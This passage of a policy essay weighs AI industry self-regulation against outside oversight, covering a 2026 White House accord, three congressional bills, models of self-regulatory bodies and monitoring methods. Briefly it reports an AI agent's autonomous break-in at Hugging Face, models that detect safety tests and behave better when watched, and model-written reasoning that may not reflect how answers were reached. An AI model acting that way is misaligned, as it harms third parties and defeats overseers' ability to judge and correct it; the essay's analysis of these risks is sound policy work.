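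A better reputation with the public may not buy the companies much freedom from regulation, as the seven-country survey suggested, so legislators are a more promising audience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying out the accord costs a company $5 million and that a strict federal law would cost it $400 million. Signing then pays if it lowers the chance of the law by more than

$5 million ÷ $400 million = 1.25 percentage points

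Companies may sign a commitment that demands little of them even if they expect little from it. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they expected this one to prevent a law, or that they intended to change what they do.

Lawsuits give AI developers a stronger reason to change. Duball describes a class action that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. They allege that OpenAI broke California's law on computer fraud, and argue that the company isn't excused because its system acted autonomously. If courts accept this, a developer will have to pay for break-ins by its agents even if nobody at the company ordered them. Better containment would then save the developer money, regardless of any commitment to the White House.

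Anthropic warned investors, in the prospectus for its share offering, that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The warning shows that its lawyers took the risk seriously enough to include it, but not that Anthropic expects to lose. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus because leaving one out can itself lead to a lawsuit.

When Trump named the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony, which nobody can do under the accord. The SEC needed similar powers to prove what Nasdaq's dealers were doing. But the FTC's role is narrower than the SEC's. It can act if a company misled customers about its safeguards, but has no general power to decide whether a model is safe enough to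 release.

### The case for self-policing and the case against it

Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and said on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. He sees AI as a race with China that has no second place. He also argued that these models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. That argument is hard to reconcile with the accord, which depends on outside auditors examining the models. Government experts can also do this if the company gives them access. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Claude Mythos Preview.

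The administration also intervenes more than its speeches suggest. In August it announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it, according to Hiscott and colleagues. Hashim and colleagues think a bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, companies face more government control than the accord suggests, but the public can't see what standard the government applies.

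Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord's aim of providing some regulation while leaving room for innovation, and noted that innovation includes better methods of making models safe. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Their view has some merit, because nobody yet knows which controls work best on systems like those that attacked Hugging Face, and a detailed law written in the autumn of 2026 might have required the wrong ones. That uncertainty is a weaker reason for keeping audit results private, since publishing them would help everyone learn which controls work.

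Critics mostly object to the companies' incentives. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, because developers make unsafe decisions and the public suffers for them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when hacking incidents would become more serious as models improved. Bill Gates had said the week before that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, had also criticised the idea.

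Pascal's point about the race is hard to answer. The accord calls for each company to control its own models but not to wait for the others, so a developer that finds a serious problem in January will still have to choose between fixing it and keeping up. Hassabis's proposal for a coordinated slowdown addressed this conflict directly.

### Microsoft's call for mandatory testing

Microsoft stayed out of the accord but joined another set of promises in early December. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the ten Dumfries House Principles, named after a house in Scotland where King Charles III had invited AI companies and others to meet. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles, so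 the companies did not write the first version as Zuckerberg had for Trump. But the principles commit companies to "a human-centred approach", which an outsider would find harder to check than a promise to hire an auditor by a certain date.

That month Microsoft also called for a law requiring governments to test the most advanced models before their release (*AI Safety Can’t Wait*, 2026). Microsoft wants public officials to do this in addition to companies and private auditors because such models may have abilities that nobody has seen before, their risks are less well understood, and governments hold expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. A private auditor, for example, may not be allowed to see the secret information it needs to judge whether a model's advice on weapons is accurate.

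Microsoft wants governments to keep authority over the requirements but build on the standards that industry has already developed. This would be co-regulation. It would give the proposed Standards Authority a useful role, because officials could adopt its tests without having to trust its verdicts. Microsoft also wants a debate on whether the law should prohibit the most dangerous capabilities.

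The proposal partly serves Microsoft's own interests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make the strongest models, so the testing would at first apply mainly to them, while Microsoft could use the results to reassure customers who buy AI from it. But Microsoft owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI and is developing its own models, so it would bear some of the cost of delays. The rule it asked for would also apply to its own models if they caught up.

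Members of Congress had begun to write such rules. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. It relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
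- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The first two could build on the accord, because the auditors that companies hire in December might later apply to become the official checkers. Then the companies' early choices would influence the law even though the accord had failed to prevent it. The SAFE AI Act makes this less likely, since the government would do the testing itself.

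None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. The companies may have hoped the accord would forestall legislation, but within ten weeks legislators had drafted stricter rules, and Democrats were about to take control of Congress. A bill still has to pass, however, and Trump opposes federal legislation. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. If it became law, the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

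## When self-regulation can replace outside oversight

Three bills in Congress would put AI developers under a federal regulator, while President Trump prefers to let the companies police themselves. The record of other industries offers some evidence on who is right. Seven conditions seem to matter most:

- **Backstop:** a public authority can step in, and firms believe it would.
- **Shared fate:** one firm's failure hurts the others.
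- **Visibility:** outsiders can observe what firms do, or the results.
- **Sanctions:** a firm that breaks the rules loses something, up to its place in the industry.
- **Coverage:** the rules reach every firm that could cause the harm.
- **Independence:** the people who judge a firm do not depend on it.
- **Warning:** small failures come before irreversible ones.

| Case | Backstop | Shared fate | Visibility | Sanctions | Coverage | Independence | Warning |
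|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco research council | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Responsible Care, to 2000 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| INPO (nuclear power) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| FINRA (stockbroking) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Technology firms' ethics programmes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
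| AI developers' safety research | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
| AI pledges and frameworks, 2023–2025 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Unclear |
| White House accord, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Unclear |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. The tobacco companies shared a fate as fully as the nuclear utilities did, but they used their joint organisation to defend cigarettes. A shared fate gives firms a reason to act together, whether to fix a problem or to hide it. The tobacco companies did eventually face a court, but Judge Kessler's ruling came more than fifty years after the Frank Statement, too late to deter executives in 1954. Their council included most of the industry but had no rules on how companies made or sold cigarettes, so it gets a "No" for both sanctions and coverage.

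Responsible Care gets a "Yes" for visibility only because a law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases. INPO's entry for sanctions depends on whether penalties imposed by its allies count. A bad INPO grade raises a utility's insurance premium, but Philadelphia Electric tolerated bad grades until the NRC closed its Peach Bottom plant.

Stockbroking firms' fortunes are only loosely tied together, since a careful firm loses little when a distant rival cheats a customer. Firms therefore have little reason to police each other, but FINRA can still regulate them because brokers have to join and it can end their careers. Strength in one condition for self-regulation can thus partly make up for weakness in another.

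The AI pledges get a "No" for backstop because that rating covers the years before state laws and European fines, which would now justify a "Partly". The White House accord gets a "Partly" for independence because each company chooses its own auditor.

INPO and FINRA meet the most conditions, and both work alongside a government agency with greater powers. None of the eight is a clear example of self-regulation replacing outside oversight. This doesn't prove that self-regulation can't replace it, because people mostly study industries that have had a disaster or a scandal, and self-regulation that works may attract no attention.

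### Why an industry body enforces too little

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) explains why an industry body like FINRA needs government oversight. It models a body that investigates its members for fraud and cares only about their welfare. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) bases an experiment on this model.

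A client gives a broker money to invest. The investment returns either 20 or 200, and only the broker sees which. A dishonest broker can report 20 when the truth is 200 and keep the other 180. The client can rely on the industry body to catch and punish such lies, or can pay the broker a success fee so large that honesty is more profitable. In a simplified version, where the broker is indifferent to risk and loses everything if caught, honesty pays if

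fee ≥ (1 − p) × 180

where p is the chance of an investigation. If p is 67%, a fee of about 59 is enough. If p is 32%, the client must pay about 122.

Competition for clients would normally drive brokers' fees down, but no sensible client accepts a fee below the minimum that keeps a broker from cheating. By investigating rarely, the industry body keeps the fee high for all its members without their having to agree on a price. An earlier version of the model, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000), shows that if brokers are indifferent to risk, control over enforcement is worth as much to them as a monopoly. The body doesn't abandon investigations altogether because clients with better uses for their money would leave.

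The government can then add its own investigations. These cost more than the industry's (40 each, compared with 10 in the main version of the experiment). Clients ultimately pay for them, so the government investigates only if clients would still gain.

| The industry body investigates | Members' gain with no government | Government's best response | Members' gain after the response | Clients' gain after the response |
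|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | Investigate 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% of the time | 17 | Investigate a further 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% of the time | 11 | Do nothing | 11 | 13 |

Left alone, the body chooses 32%, which earns its members 17 and leaves clients with 7. If the government might step in, the body does best by choosing 67%, which is just enough to keep the government out. Its members then earn 11, rather than the 10 or 8 they would earn otherwise. Clients' gain nearly doubles to 13, although the government investigates nobody.

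Van Koten and Ortmann tested this on 168 people in Prague, who played the industry body or the government over ten rounds. By the last few rounds, 50–60% of pairs made the choices the theory predicts, compared with 11% expected by chance. Those playing the government almost always responded sensibly by the end. Most mistakes came from those playing the industry, who had to work out how the government would react. Participants could see the payoffs, but a real company has to guess whether an agency will act, so the threat may well be less effective outside the laboratory.

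The threat also weakens if the government is bad at investigating, and disappears if it can't investigate at all. When Van Koten and Ortmann raised the cost of a government investigation from 40 to 55, the rate that would keep the government out fell from 67% to 54%.

The industry body must also stick to the policy it announces. Van Koten (2021), in *Self-regulation and governmental oversight*, finds that if the body can't commit to its policy, the government may have to supervise both it and its members. The NASD, for example, had rules against dealers who refused to honour their prices, but a committee dismissed most of the complaints.

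Even genuine investigations can leave customers worse off. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), by the same three economists, shows that investigations by an industry body can displace the penalties that customers would otherwise impose through a firm's reputation. King and Lenox similarly suspected that membership of Responsible Care protected polluters from criticism.

### Which firms keep their promises

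Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when firms keep their promises to regulate themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their promises.

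The finding about explicit threats seems to conflict with DeMarzo and colleagues' model, in which the threat of government action makes an industry body stricter. But a threat against a particular plant differs from a general expectation that regulators are watching. A manager who makes a promise to escape a penalty has little reason to keep it once the danger has passed. Regulators may also threaten the plants they already distrust, in which case the threat would be a result of the problem, not its cause.

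Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Their evidence suggests that voluntary programmes are unlikely to reform the worst firms. It also suggests that an AI developer's promise would be more credible if an agency regularly inspected that developer and its rivals.

### Penalties that rise in steps

A regulator's most severe penalty is often too severe to use. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, give the example of taking a television station off the air. A regulator with no other weapon can hardly use it for an ordinary offence, and the station knows this. They recommend a pyramid of penalties instead, such as this one:

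1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil fine
4. Criminal prosecution
5. Temporary suspension of the firm's licence
6. Permanent loss of the licence

The regulator starts with persuasion, moves to a harsher measure each time the firm resists, and eases off when the firm cooperates. Most cases should end at persuasion, because the firm can see what will follow if it resists. Ayres and Braithwaite expect regulators with harsher final penalties to be gentler day to day.

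Rising penalties also discourage stalling. Suppose delaying a safeguard saves a developer $5 million a month. A single $1 million fine won't deter it. If the fine starts at $1 million and doubles every month, delay becomes unprofitable in the fourth month, when the fine reaches $8 million.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid for whole industries. An industry starts with self-regulation and keeps it as long as it works. If it fails, the government moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, and the government approves them and punishes breaches that the firm doesn't deal with itself. If that fails too, the government writes the rules and decides when to punish breaches. As a last resort, punishment becomes automatic.

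Ayres and Braithwaite's evidence is suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a group that had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that they can't tell from the data whether these regulators achieved more than others. A regulator that never uses its powers may have frightened firms into behaving well, or it may have grown too friendly with them. Ayres and Braithwaite want citizens' groups to take part in regulation as well, to guard against the second possibility.

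FINRA can use most of the steps in the first pyramid, from informal warnings to expulsion, but the federal government can use far fewer with AI developers. It can persuade developers, investigate them for deceiving customers and prosecute crimes, but it has no clear power to fine a developer for inadequate safeguards or suspend its right to release models. California's law comes close to enforced self-regulation, except that no official has to approve the framework a developer writes.

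### How frontier AI measures up

Frontier AI has some advantages for self-regulation that the chemical industry lacked. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and only once or twice a year. These companies also share an interest in avoiding a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a scheme that prevented an "AI Three Mile Island" could raise their profits as well as safety.

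But having few firms to watch helps a government regulator just as much. The 2025 paper uses this point to argue for compulsory oversight, in which developers would notify the government before a large training run and share their safety test results. The advantage may also be shrinking. *Beyond Training* points out that developers increasingly improve models after training, by letting them reason for longer or connecting them to other software, and that others can compress capable models to run on ordinary computers.

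Developers' technical knowledge is a better argument for self-regulation. Kidd (2022), writing about industries in general, argues that firms know more than the government about what they regulate, but that political pressures may distort firms' decisions more than the government's. The Council on Foreign Relations says that people able to test frontier models properly are the scarcest resource and increasingly work for private companies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) predicts that any supervisor will depend on the developer for access and for help understanding what it sees, and will hire people who have worked for a developer or later will.

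In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, though, a government can make an industry body stricter only if it can investigate. A government that lacks expertise therefore has reason to let industry do much of the testing, but also to build up its own expertise, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute.

Competition makes it harder for AI developers to restrain one another than it was for the nuclear utilities. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants to a market often do better than the pioneers, which would make rushing less valuable. AI companies don't seem to be counting on this, since Anthropic cited the fear of falling behind as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

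Agreements between companies are also weakest when a company has the most to lose. As *Who Can Say No?* points out, a developer told to stop work it has spent years on can withdraw from the agreement, restructure itself or move the work to another country. The planned Standards Authority would have no power over a developer that left or never joined. The government could change this by making access to the most advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight, as the 2025 paper suggests, though this wouldn't affect people who already have a model they can run.

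Safety is also hard to measure. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that test results carry uncertainty that testers don't report, and that a certificate may mean little once the developer has changed the system. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that models can often detect that they are undergoing a safety test. AI inspectors may therefore have to allow for the system itself behaving better under observation, whereas nuclear inspectors had to allow for this only in operators.

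The hardest condition to meet is that harm should give warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good self-regulation would leave a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and bad self-regulation a 3% chance. The chance of getting through ten years safely is 0.99^10, or about 90%, with the good kind and 0.97^10, or about 74%, with the bad. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would still be unsure after ten safe years:

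0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.74) ≈ 55%

Yearly figures, which King and Lenox used to judge Responsible Care, cannot show how well protection against rare disasters works. An AI regulator would therefore have to learn from smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. *Beyond Training* recommends copying aviation, where incident reporting is separate from legal blame and investigators are independent of both airlines and regulators. Even then, the worst failure might not resemble the smaller ones before it.

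Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers of the company whose model caused it. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, an industry body without outside oversight still enforces some rules because clients can take their money elsewhere. A hospital attacked by an AI model it has never used has no business to withdraw, so an AI industry body might have even less reason to be strict.

A small, expert industry is more likely to set up a self-regulatory body, and to have inspectors who understand what they see. But small size and expertise do little to restrain a developer that refuses to join or decides to leave, so self-regulation seems unable to replace outside oversight of frontier AI.

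### Checks that need an outside certifier

Some technical checks don't work at all unless somebody outside the companies vouches for them. Samar Ansari, in *Beyond Training*, examines 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use, and rates how useful each would be under four kinds of governance. Of the 80 ratings, only three are "blocked", and all three are for industry self-regulation:

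- A sealed part of a computer confirms which model is running and that nobody has altered it.
- A mathematical proof shows that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model.
- A certificate generated by the hardware records what work the computer did.

Suppose a developer promises to run only the version of a model that passed its safety tests. A sealed chip could confirm that the developer is running that version, but somebody has to check that the chip is genuine and keep a record of which version passed. If the developer does both, the confirmation is worth little more than the developer's promise.

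Ansari rates seven of the 20 methods as central tools for a national regulator, but only one for an industry regulating itself. That method is reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This can reveal some attempts at misuse, but the written reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer, and a company running the model can hide that reasoning.

Ansari defines self-regulation as excluding an independent certifier, which narrows the argument. Ansari also says that companies could set up accredited laboratories or hire outside auditors, which might unblock the three checks. The mathematical proofs and hardware certificates aren't ready for commercial use, so a government couldn't rely on them yet either. For now, the certifier matters mainly for the sealed chips.

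The certifier's independence would still matter for the planned Standards Authority, which is supposed to approve auditors. The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid agencies to rate their investments before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that no money from AI companies go towards deciding what counts as "safe". Companies could instead pay for testing tools that all evaluators would share, which would let them contribute expertise without choosing the pass mark.

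### A first stage or a reason to wait

The best argument for self-regulation is that it can start before anyone knows what a good law would require. Companies can try a safeguard, drop it if it fails and share what they learn. The laws in California, New York and Europe drew on frameworks that developers had written voluntarily. Hassabis's proposal would plan the move from voluntary to mandatory in advance. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and once the process had been shown to work, the review would be required for release in the United States.

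*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, published by Lawfare, proposes a body like FINRA under federal supervision. Because industry would fund it, the body could pay its staff market wages, which government agencies usually can't. The proposal accepts that companies might capture the body, but argues that they already have great influence through opaque lobbying and that a formal, public process would be an improvement. This argument is good if the process really is public and the government can overrule the result, but much weaker if the body is private and keeps its findings secret.

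Self-regulation can also remain useful once a law exists, as INPO's pressure on Peach Bottom's owner showed. An industry body can hold companies to a higher standard than the law does, because a company that falls short of the higher standard doesn't have to be shut down.

The strongest argument against self-regulation is that it can delay a law until after the period when it would do most good. To prevent compulsory rules, tobacco companies promoted voluntary agreements that they knew didn't work. In AI, companies could release several generations of more capable models during a delay of a few years. *Who Can Say No?* accepts that contracts can help in the meantime, but argues that durable oversight of the most powerful systems needs a law with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that even companies acting in good faith fail on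 accountability under voluntary commitments, because no institution can make them change or withdraw a model. The European Union's powers and the new state laws have since partly answered that objection.

A voluntary programme may also weaken just when people have come to rely on it. If companies restrain themselves because they expect a law, a programme that makes the law less likely gives them less reason to continue that restraint. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after American policymakers had lost interest in regulation, although it also gave other reasons.

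Voluntary commitments don't seem to have stopped legislators from acting on AI so far, given the state laws and the three bills in Congress. But none of those bills has passed, and the president can point to the accord as a reason to wait. Under Hassabis's plan, developers could likewise stay in the voluntary stage indefinitely unless someone defines in advance what it means for the review process to have "proved itself". Congress could prevent this by passing a law now that makes the review compulsory on a set date unless Congress votes to extend the trial.
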